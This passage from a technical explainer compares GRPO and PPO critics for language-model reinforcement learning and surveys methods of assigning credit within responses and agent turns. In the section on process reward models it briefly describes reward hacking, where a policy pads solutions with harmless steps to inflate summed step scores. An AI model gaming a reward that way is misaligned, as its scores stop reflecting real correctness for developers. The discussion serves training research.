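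Larger groups are less often uniform. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for GRPO with the division, a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 responses to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69. But if the number of responses per batch is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Wei and colleagues compared gradients for different group sizes in maths training and found that 16 was close to the best at every batch size they measured.

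### How a critic assigns advantages

With a pass/fail reward, the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ is an estimated probability of success. PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the surprise at each token, meaning any reward that arrives there plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the final $V$ is zero. The advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from token $t$ onwards:

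$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, a token's advantage equals its own surprise. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the prediction made just before the token.

Suppose the critic predicts a 60% chance of success before a certain step and 20% after it, and the answer turns out to be wrong. At $\lambda=0$, the step gets an advantage of −0.4, and later steps that leave the prediction at 20% get zero. At $\lambda=1$, the step gets −0.6 and the steps right after it get −0.2. GRPO would give all of these steps the same negative advantage.

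Lower values of $\lambda$ make the advantage depend more on the critic's later predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. This reduces noise because the advantage depends less on what happened to follow. But if the critic is wrong, the average gradient is wrong too, and averaging over more responses doesn't correct it. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, and a bad one makes the gradient noisier without changing its average.

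Bootstrapping also weakens the reward's direct effect on early tokens. If the critic is untrained and predicts the same value everywhere, every surprise is zero except the last one. A token $n$ steps before the end then gets that last surprise multiplied by $\lambda^n$. At the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, this weight is 0.006 at 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000 tokens. In a response of 10,000 tokens, nearly all tokens effectively depend on the critic alone for their learning signal.

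### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Developers who first applied PPO to long reasoning often kept two practices from preference training: setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 and initializing the critic from a reward model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this combination consistently made responses much shorter and reduced accuracy soon after training began.

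They traced the shortening to the critic, which had been initialized from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished text a lower score the earlier it breaks off. As a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the response goes on, whether or not the reasoning is any good. Each rise produces a positive prediction error, and these errors add up most for early tokens, which have the most text after them. The policy learned to favour early tokens, and the long chains of reasoning disappeared.

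The low $\lambda$ also kept the critic from improving. PPO usually trains the critic towards a target that uses the same $\lambda$. For early tokens, that target consisted almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions and included hardly any of the actual reward.

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs to PPO. Before reinforcement learning began, they froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on the rewards these earned. During reinforcement learning, they used $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. On AIME problems with an 8,000-token context, ordinary PPO reached 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. With a 16,000-token context, GRPO reached 38.9% and the repaired PPO 48.8%. Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150, and the researchers suspect that longer training made it overfit.

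The paper also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99, and only 29.4% at 1, worse than GRPO. In this experiment, the critic's predictions within the response were useful, and using the critic only as a baseline, at $\lambda = 1$, lost much of the benefit.

A fixed $\lambda$ still treats a response of 500 tokens and one of 10,000 in the same way. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tie it to the response length $l$:

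$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

The weights in GAE add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, so this setting spreads them over about 5% of the response. At 1,000 tokens $\lambda$ is 0.98, and at 10,000 it is 0.998. The final reward still has almost no direct effect on the beginning of the response, because its weight at the first token is about $2\times10^{-9}$ at any length. The early tokens get their credit through the critic, which helps explain why preparing the critic mattered so much in the experiments.

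| Version, trained from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without training the critic in advance | 11% |
| VAPO with the same $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33% |
| VAPO with a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | 45% |
| DAPO, with no critic | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |

The critic accounts for only part of the 10-point lead over DAPO. *VAPO* also adds a loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without that loss the score was 54%. It also uses DAPO's changes to clipping, and it samples 16 responses per prompt even though it has a critic. Sampling each prompt only once lowered the score to 55%.

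### Whether critics notice mistakes

One reason to use a critic is to tell good steps from bad ones. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can do this. The study sampled many continuations from several points in each response to estimate the true chance of success there, and checked whether the critic's predictions rose and fell in the same places. An ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin toss. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4 points.

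Their alternative makes the critic predict changes instead of separate values. Each new token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far, eventual success})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far, eventual failure})},$$

so their critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total to a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as an ordinary critic. Average maths scores rose by 7.0 points over PPO on one Qwen3 model and 8.4 on another.

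When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy, the new one got the direction right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary one 50.7%. That two-point improvement doesn't easily account for gains of seven or eight points in the final scores, so the new critic may help mainly as a steadier baseline. Wei and colleagues also found that a much more accurate critic made little difference to the policy. They gave one maths critic the reference answer and solution and withheld them from another. By the last token, the critic with the solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the other explained 53%, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points. The two critics were almost equally good near the beginning of a response, and accurate predictions near the end seem to add little.

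### Batch size and the value of a critic

Most comparisons of PPO with GRPO use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models. In each setting, the two methods started from the same policy and maximised the same objective, but computed advantages differently. PPO used the length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the first token of a long response, these values give the final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, so a lower $\alpha$ means heavier reliance on the critic. All three rely on the critic less than VAPO, which sets $\alpha$ to 0.05.

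Their account of the trade-off uses the cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of trajectories in the batch. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Setting $c=1$ and $\nu=T-1$ gives the formula from the earlier example, where one choice among $T$ was decisive. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the batch gradient's cosine with the true gradient above $c$.

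A critic that bootstraps usually lowers $\nu$ at the expense of $c$, so PPO should do better with small batches and GRPO with large ones. If both PPO's alignment and its noise scale are lower, and PPO leads in small batches, the two methods draw level at

$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2},$$

with $P$ for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. For example, take invented values of $c_G=1$ and $\nu_G=4{,}000$ for GRPO, and $c_P=0.8$ and $\nu_P=1{,}000$ for PPO. GRPO then overtakes at about 4,300 trajectories. If lighter bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 2,000, GRPO would need about 16,500.

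Longer tasks can make the noise worse. In REINFORCE, every action adds a random push to the gradient. Pushes from different actions are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add up, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't make the total larger. If the average squared length of each push is at most $C$, and $g$ is the true gradient, then for $H$ actions

$$\nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2}-1.$$

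The upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the horizon if $g$ stays the same size. The bound is loose, though, and in one control task the actual variance was only about 2% of it. The proof also covers only plain REINFORCE, not the advantages used in GRPO or PPO, so the growth of their noise has to be measured.

The researchers measured the noise scale in HalfCheetah, a simulated robot runner with six controls. GRPO's noise scale was 144 when an episode lasted 5 actions and 4,032 when it lasted 200. With a batch of 64, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.55 of its ceiling for the short episodes and 0.125 for the long ones. Reaching 0.9 of the ceiling would take roughly 600 and 17,000 trajectories, respectively. These figures come from a small network in a simulation, and a developer can't apply them to a language model. The formula fit well in HalfCheetah, with a median error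 of 0.003 in the cosine. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, as expected, but it had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons.

### When GRPO catches up

In Pendulum, a simpler task in which the policy swings up and balances a pole, GRPO needed larger batches in longer episodes to overtake the PPO version with the heaviest bootstrapping: 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 and 65,536 for 200. In HalfCheetah episodes of 200 actions, GRPO did not catch up with the two PPO versions with lighter bootstrapping, even at a batch of 65,536. Across both tasks and all episode lengths, GRPO matched or beat PPO in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch.

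Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 maths problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent on computer terminal tasks, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table gives average scores on separate test benchmarks.

| Task | Batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
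| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, GRPO clearly beat the PPO version with the heaviest bootstrapping from 1,024 responses onwards and tied with the other two. In the terminal tasks, GRPO needed 2,048 trajectories to tie. The PPO versions with lighter bootstrapping never fell clearly behind in either setting, so they are the safer choice for a developer who wants a critic.

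The terminal results matter more in practice than PPO's lead in the smallest maths batches, since few developers train on 4 or 16 responses at a time. However, developers often train coding agents on small batches. The run described earlier used 128 trajectories per update (16 attempts at each of 8 tasks), and PPO led by 3 to 5 points at that size.

Training a critic also takes compute, but needing fewer trajectories can save more than the critic uses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 trajectories per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. Those estimates exclude the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic in advance, which was done once for all the PPO runs. Even with all 50 hours added to a single run, PPO would need less than half of GRPO's compute. At 2,048 trajectories per update, the two methods scored equally and GRPO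 used 18% to 29% less compute.

Wei and colleagues trained only one model per language task, and each terminal result comes from a single training run, so its error estimate covers variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also used more data. A small-batch GRPO run with more updates might have closed part of the gap. The maths and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length, so the later tie in the terminal tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. Wei and colleagues tested their explanation in terms of alignment and noise only in the control tasks.

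### What speaks for each choice

GRPO is the better default when responses take little compute to generate and batches are large, as in single-turn maths with a thousand or more responses per update. In that setting, it reaches the same scores as a method with a learned critic, without a second model to store, prepare and debug. It needs several attempts from the same starting point and a pass rate high enough to produce groups with both successes and failures. With graded rewards, GRPO is safer without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

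A critic is worth trying when each trajectory is long and takes a lot of compute, and an update can use only a few hundred. It is also the natural option when the software can't restart a task from the same state, because PPO can learn from one attempt per task. But the evidence for critics comes from ones that were trained on real rewards before the policy started to change, with $\lambda=1$ for their own targets. PPO without those precautions scored 5% on AIME, where GRPO-style training reached 50%, so a developer who can't spare the effort to prepare and check a critic is better off with GRPO, even for long tasks.

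## Finding which part of a response earned the reward

Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, and one response contains a sign error, corrects it in a later check, and reaches the right answer. With the group's average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, every token in that response gets an advantage of +0.4, so the update makes both the sign error and the check that corrected it more likely. If a response's only error is in its last line and makes the answer wrong, every token gets an advantage of −0.6, including those in the correct steps.

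These errors in credit average out over enough responses. If 20% of the responses with the sign error recover from it, the error's average advantage is $0.2\times0.4-0.8\times0.6=-0.4$, which correctly discourages it. But a batch seldom contains the same error enough times for this averaging to work. Researchers have tried four ways of assigning credit more precisely within each response: sampling continuations from the middle, giving the critic extra information, having another model score every step, and comparing every token with a teacher's prediction.

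### Sampling continuations from the middle of a response

Branching cuts a response off at some point, samples $K$ continuations from the policy and averages their rewards. The average estimates $V(s_t)$, the chance of success from that point. The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If the check in the example raises the chance of success to 0.9, its credit is as follows.

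| Part of the response | Success rate before | Success rate after | Credit from branching | Credit from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Check that finds it | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Rest of the solution | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The credits from branching add up to +0.4, which is the reward minus the success rate at the start. Branching gives the sign error a credit of −0.4 straight away, while the group average would give it that credit only over many responses.

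*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaced PPO's critic with branching. It split each maths solution into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, sampled nine continuations from each boundary, and gave all the tokens in a step the same advantage. It used the continuations only to estimate success rates, not as training data.

They also tested how well an ordinary critic ranks steps. From a shared starting point they sampled five possible next steps, measured the true success rate after each with 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. The usual measure of a critic's quality didn't reveal this, since the critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards. A critic can score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard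 ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

On school and competition maths, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models tested, which had 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9.

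More accurate value estimates may not explain all of VinePPO's gain over PPO, because the two methods also use the estimates differently. The PPO runs worked best at $\lambda=1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, while VinePPO credits each step with the change in estimated value across that step.

Those responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the number of tokens needed for branching rises steeply with response length. With $n$ evenly spaced branching points and $K$ continuations from each, a continuation is on average about half as long as the response, so branching generates roughly $nK/2$ times as many tokens as the response itself. With nine continuations per point, that is 90 times as many tokens for 20 points and 450 times as many for 100 points. Some of the later methods in Zhang's survey generate fewer tokens by branching only between larger segments.

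Small samples also make the credit noisy. With nine continuations at each point, the estimated fall from 0.6 to 0.2 has a standard error of 0.21, and about one time in twenty the estimate shows no fall. Detecting a change of 0.05 around a success rate of one half would take about 800 continuations per point. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so much of the credit within a single response can be noise. But the noise is unbiased, so it cancels over many updates, and it disappears where all continuations end the same way.

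Feeding the text back doesn't restore the exact internal state of the sampling software, which can add more noise. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by repeating identical branches. For an agent, the software must also restore the files and programs the agent was working with, which is often impossible.

### A critic that reads other responses

Running a critic takes much less compute than generating thousands of continuations, but the critic must predict the reward well enough to replace them. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that prediction is harder in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished response is a poor guide to the final reward. To predict that reward, an ordinary critic has to infer both the correct answer and how the policy usually continues from that point in the response.

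In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each prompt and graded them. To help their critic score a response, they gave it others from the same group, each marked with its reward. The critic then predicted the chance of success at every token of the response being scored. Researchers call this extra information privileged because the policy never receives it. The policy doesn't need it, since developers use the critic only during training.

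Subtracting the critic's prediction as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if the critic's extra information $I$ is independent of the next token $a_t$, given the text so far. Separately sampled responses meet this condition, but the rest of the response that the critic is scoring does not, because it depends on $a_t$.

A critic fails completely if its input reveals the outcome. It can predict 1 at every token of a successful response and 0 at every token of a failed one. The prediction then always equals the reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Manvi and colleagues tested this by training such a critic. Its training loss fell to zero, and on new data its predictions had zero correlation with those of their main critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic with no extra information and 0.70 for one given the correct answer. A very low training loss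 can therefore be a sign that the outcome has leaked into the critic's input.

The true chance of success from a given point doesn't depend on what the policy wrote in its other attempts, so independent responses don't change the ideal prediction. They only help the critic get closer to it. In a test on 16 responses, they cut the average squared error in the middle third of a response from 0.29, for the ordinary critic, to 0.12. Always predicting 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse in that third than a constant guess. Adding more responses helped with diminishing returns, as each doubling of their number reduced the loss by about 10%.

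The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with 1,024 scored responses per method. The table shows accuracy on two maths competitions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda=0.99$ | 17.3% | 55.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda=0$ | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| PPO, privileged critic, $\lambda=0.99$ | 16.6% | 57.4% |
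| PPO, privileged critic, $\lambda=0$ | 29.3% | 70.3% |

The better critic barely helped at $\lambda=0.99$ but helped a lot at $\lambda=0$, where each token's credit is the change in predicted success. This suggests that VinePPO's gain also came partly from using value changes directly as credit.

However, the two methods didn't use the same total amount of sampling. The privileged critic was first trained on a large collection with 32 responses per prompt, and it was given additional responses for each of the 1,024 that it scored, while GRPO used neither. The result shows that accurate credit lets a policy learn a lot from a few updates, but it doesn't show that the whole procedure takes less compute.

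The critic also stayed fixed throughout this short run, but in a long run its predictions would become outdated as the policy changed. Memory is another limit, because 32 responses, each at the experiment's cap of 32,000 tokens, would need a context of about a million tokens.

### Scoring every step with a separate model

A process reward model reads a partial solution and scores its latest step. Human annotators can label the training examples, but this takes a lot of expert time. Zhang describes how Math-Shepherd (2024) automated the labeling. It samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM (2024) reduces the sampling with a divide-and-conquer search. If every continuation from the middle of a solution fails, the error is probably in the first half, and the search can continue there.

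Developers can do this branching only once, when they build the training set, and then score new solutions with a single pass of the trained model. But the labels depend on the policy that wrote the continuations. A step from which an early policy usually failed to complete the solution may be a good step for a later one.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons in DeepSeek's report. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into small steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also says that a learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline to stay up to date.

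DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial responses and uses a value model to decide which to extend. The value model was so hard to train that the policy could not keep improving through search. VinePPO's branching avoids this problem because it uses the actual rewards of finished continuations, and it only evaluates existing responses instead of searching for better ones.

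One way for a policy to exploit step scores is padding. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the 0.1 marks a fatal error. If training maximises the sum, this solution earns 2.8. Adding ten harmless restatements of the problem at 0.9 each raises the sum to 11.8, although the answer is still wrong. PURE (2025), another method in Zhang's survey, instead values a state by the expected lowest score still to come:

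$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}\Big].$$

Both versions of the example then have a minimum of 0.1, so padding doesn't raise the score. Taking the minimum doesn't help if the model wrongly gives the fatal step 0.9 as well. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so mistakes that the model overrates tend to become more common in the policy's responses.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, prevent padding in a different way. They take an ordinary preference reward model $r$, which learned to score whole responses, and give each token the change it makes to the score:

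$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t}).$$

These rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, so extra text earns nothing unless it raises the final score. The method needs no new training and improved PPO in question-answering tests, as judged by the reward model itself and by GPT-4. Its weakness is that a reward model may rate an unfinished response low merely because it is incomplete, the same bias that ruined PPO's critics in long reasoning.

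DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to judge has since weakened. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) had two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each find the first passage with an error in a maths solution, and kept the cases where both found one. This is practical for a few hundred test cases, but judging every step of every response in a training run takes far more compute. The objection about reward hacking still stands, because better judges and the minimum rule make errors rarer or less rewarding to exploit but don't eliminate them.

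### Taking targets from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It therefore gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which lead to situations the teacher would rarely be in. On-policy distillation uses the student's own responses instead. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and the token's advantage is

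$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. The negative of the advantage, averaged over the student's samples, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The teacher can score the text in a single parallel pass, even if the response is unfinished.

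On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's figures for an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, distillation raised a similar model's accuracy from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. These figures exclude the compute needed to train the teacher first.

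By 2026, developers were using the method to train large models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

An example from Thinking Machines shows how this kind of credit works. A question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan looks like arithmetic, and the student treated it that way, but the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a misguided line of reasoning, which is where a developer would want them. The wrong final answer got no penalty because the teacher would also have predicted it given the preceding arithmetic.

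The score measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is right. In an experiment in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student distilled with no task reward picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, while its performance stayed the same. That is useful if brevity is the aim, but distillation can pass on bad habits in the same way.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a high-scoring teacher isn't always enough, because the student and teacher also need compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already seen in training.

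### Using the model as its own teacher

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model. The teacher is a copy of the student that also receives privileged information $c$, such as a worked solution. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) writes the credit for a token as

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A token gains credit if the solution makes it more likely and loses credit if the solution makes it less likely. The idea is plausible because a closely related ratio does measure success, as *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. This ratio is a token's probability in responses that will succeed divided by its probability in responses that will fail, and its logarithm is the change in log-odds that the TPPO critic learns to predict. For the step that lowered the chance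 of success from 0.6 to 0.2, the logarithm is −1.79, so the step is six times as common in failures as in successes.

However, a model that has read a solution may not write the way the policy does when it succeeds. For example, it may go straight to the algebra. A correct response that begins by restating the problem then loses credit for the restatement, even if restating the problem helps a policy that hasn't read the solution.

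Nguyen and colleagues tested the approach with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition maths. For each response, another model wrote a helpful comment and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities with the two comments. A correct response had a higher average score than an incorrect one only 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. This should have happened more often if the scores measured credit. The researchers then tried five ways of adding the scores to the outcome advantage. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% when they used outcome rewards alone.

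An outside judge with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the comments did contain useful information, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of the total credit, measured by absolute value, but high uncertainty may only mean that several wordings are equally good.

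The same researchers also found a case where self-distillation worked. They trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions and gave the teacher only the correct answer as extra information. With the model's separate reasoning mode off, correct responses outscored incorrect ones 92% of the time, and accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With it on, correct responses scored higher 81% of the time, and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. The model, task, extra information and training objective all differed from the maths experiment, so the contrast doesn't show which difference mattered. It does support a quick test before training, which is to check whether the score ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. A score that fails this test is unlikely to provide useful credit for single tokens.

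A teacher that makes good use of a worked solution may still be bad at spotting mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models worked solutions to problems they had failed in all 12 attempts. Accuracy rose from at most 3% in fresh attempts to between 41% and 64%. But the models flagged only 13% to 26% of partial solutions that contained an error, and the worked solution did not reliably help. A model can continue correctly from a flawed partial solution without finding the error, because it can start again from the worked solution.

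Qiu and Agarwal also ran a control that many reports of success lack, in which the teacher saw only the problem. In their main comparison, the teacher used Qwen3's reasoning mode and the student did not. After 100 updates, students of the problem-only teacher outscored students of the teacher that saw the solution by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. Much of the apparent benefit of showing the teacher the solution therefore came from the teacher's reasoning mode.

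When the teacher and student both use reasoning mode, a teacher that sees only the problem is identical to the student and can't teach it anything, so any gain must come from showing the teacher the solution. In this setting, standard self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Solutions can therefore help, but in these experiments the benefit was small and depended on how the training targets were built.

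### When the measures disagree

The methods produce numbers of the same form, one per step or token, but the numbers estimate different things.

| Method | What the credit measures | Main extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Change in the policy's chance of success | Many continuations for each response | Noise when continuations are few |
| Privileged critic | The same change, as predicted by a model | A second model with a long context | Leaked outcomes or outdated predictions |
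| Process reward model | A judge's opinion of the step | Labels, and retraining as the policy changes | Steps that the judge overrates |
| Distillation | Similarity to the teacher | A suitable teacher and one pass per response | Imitation of habits that don't help |

If a policy almost always catches an arithmetic slip later, the slip hardly changes its chance of success. Branching therefore gives the slip almost no penalty, while a judge of correctness marks it as wrong. Conversely, the judge marks a sound but difficult proof strategy as correct, but branching gives it negative credit if the policy usually fails to complete the proof. That credit is right for the current policy, and may turn positive once the policy has improved. A teacher that is more likely to write a different proof would also give the strategy negative credit, even if the student could complete it.

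For a developer who wants more correct answers, the change in success probability is what matters, and other scores are useful as far as they track it. Zhang treats critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations. This check is practical even where branching at every update would take too much compute. Measuring 100 points with 256 continuations each takes 25,600 samples, as many as R1-Zero used in 50 of its 10,400 updates.

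## Dividing credit across the turns of an agent task

Checking credit against real continuations is harder when the model works as an agent, because the software has to restart the environment as well as the text. Training skips the tokens the environment returns because the model didn't write them, but those tokens influence everything it writes afterwards. Zhang, who surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment up to July 2026, puts household and shopping simulations at 5 to 20 turns and software engineering at 20 to more than 100. Controlling a desktop computer takes 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens.

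The agent also sees only part of its environment. A directory listing, for example, shows file names but not contents. Zhang points out that an action, such as opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant, can look bad afterwards and still have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Individual steps are also harder to judge. A reader can check a line of algebra on its own, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns.

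### A failure that began at turn 3

Suppose an agent has 30 turns to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. At turn 3 it runs a command that upgrades a library from version 1 to version 2. At turn 18 it writes a fix that calls a function found only in version 2. The agent's own tests pass at turn 25, and the agent submits the patch at turn 30. The checking software applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, which still has version 1, and the hidden tests fail.

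Suppose also that the policy normally solves this task half the time, and that the upgrade in turn 3 cuts its chance to 10%. With the group's average reward as the baseline, every turn gets an advantage of −0.5, including turn 5, where the agent correctly located the bug. If the agent wrote 30,000 tokens and the upgrade command took 30 of them, the mistake accounts for only 0.1% of the penalised tokens. A better division would give −0.4 to turn 3 and spread the other −0.1 over the later turns. But nothing in the log marks turn 3 as a mistake, since the upgrade ran without errors and the agent's tests passed.

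### Measuring the effect of one action

The direct way to measure the upgrade's effect is to make copies of the full state before turn 3, including the files, installed libraries, running programs and conversation. The software runs the upgrade in some copies and a different action in the others, lets the same policy finish every copy, and compares the success rates. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both sets of copies start from the same full state and use the same continuation policy, scoring and treatment of randomness.

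How much the library upgrade lowers the chance of success depends on what it is compared with. If the policy upgrades 30% of the time at this point and succeeds 50% of the time overall but only 10% of the time after upgrading, its other actions must lead to success 67% of the time. The upgrade therefore lowers the success rate by 57 percentage points compared with those other actions, and by 40 points compared with the policy's average. With 20 continuations after the upgrade and 20 after other actions, the 57-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, which is accurate enough here. But judging one turn of one attempt this way takes 40 continuations of up to 27 turns each.

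*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) needs fewer runs because it gives the real and the alternative run the same random events. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, one fifth as many pairs give the same accuracy. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes two further difficulties. Redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so a single rerun may succeed because of luck in a later step. Two steps can also cause a failure together. In the example, a different fix at turn 18 would have saved the attempt just as surely as skipping the upgrade. The paper divides credit between such steps with an estimated Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over many combinations of the others.

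Restoring only the conversation would give the wrong answer here. A new container would have version 1 of the library, so the agent would get an error as soon as it tested its fix, and would probably correct it. The upgrade would look harmless because the rerun had undone it.

A text log alone may not determine whether an action helped or harmed. In Zhang's counterexample, the agent's choice depends on a coin flip that the log doesn't record, and the text before the action is always the same. The agent acts when the coin lands heads, waits when it lands tails, and succeeds every time. If waiting on heads would have failed and acting on tails would have succeeded, acting raises the success rate by 50 points on average. If instead waiting on heads would have succeeded and acting on tails would have failed, acting lowers it by 50 points. Both cases produce the same log, so no amount of logged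 data can distinguish them.

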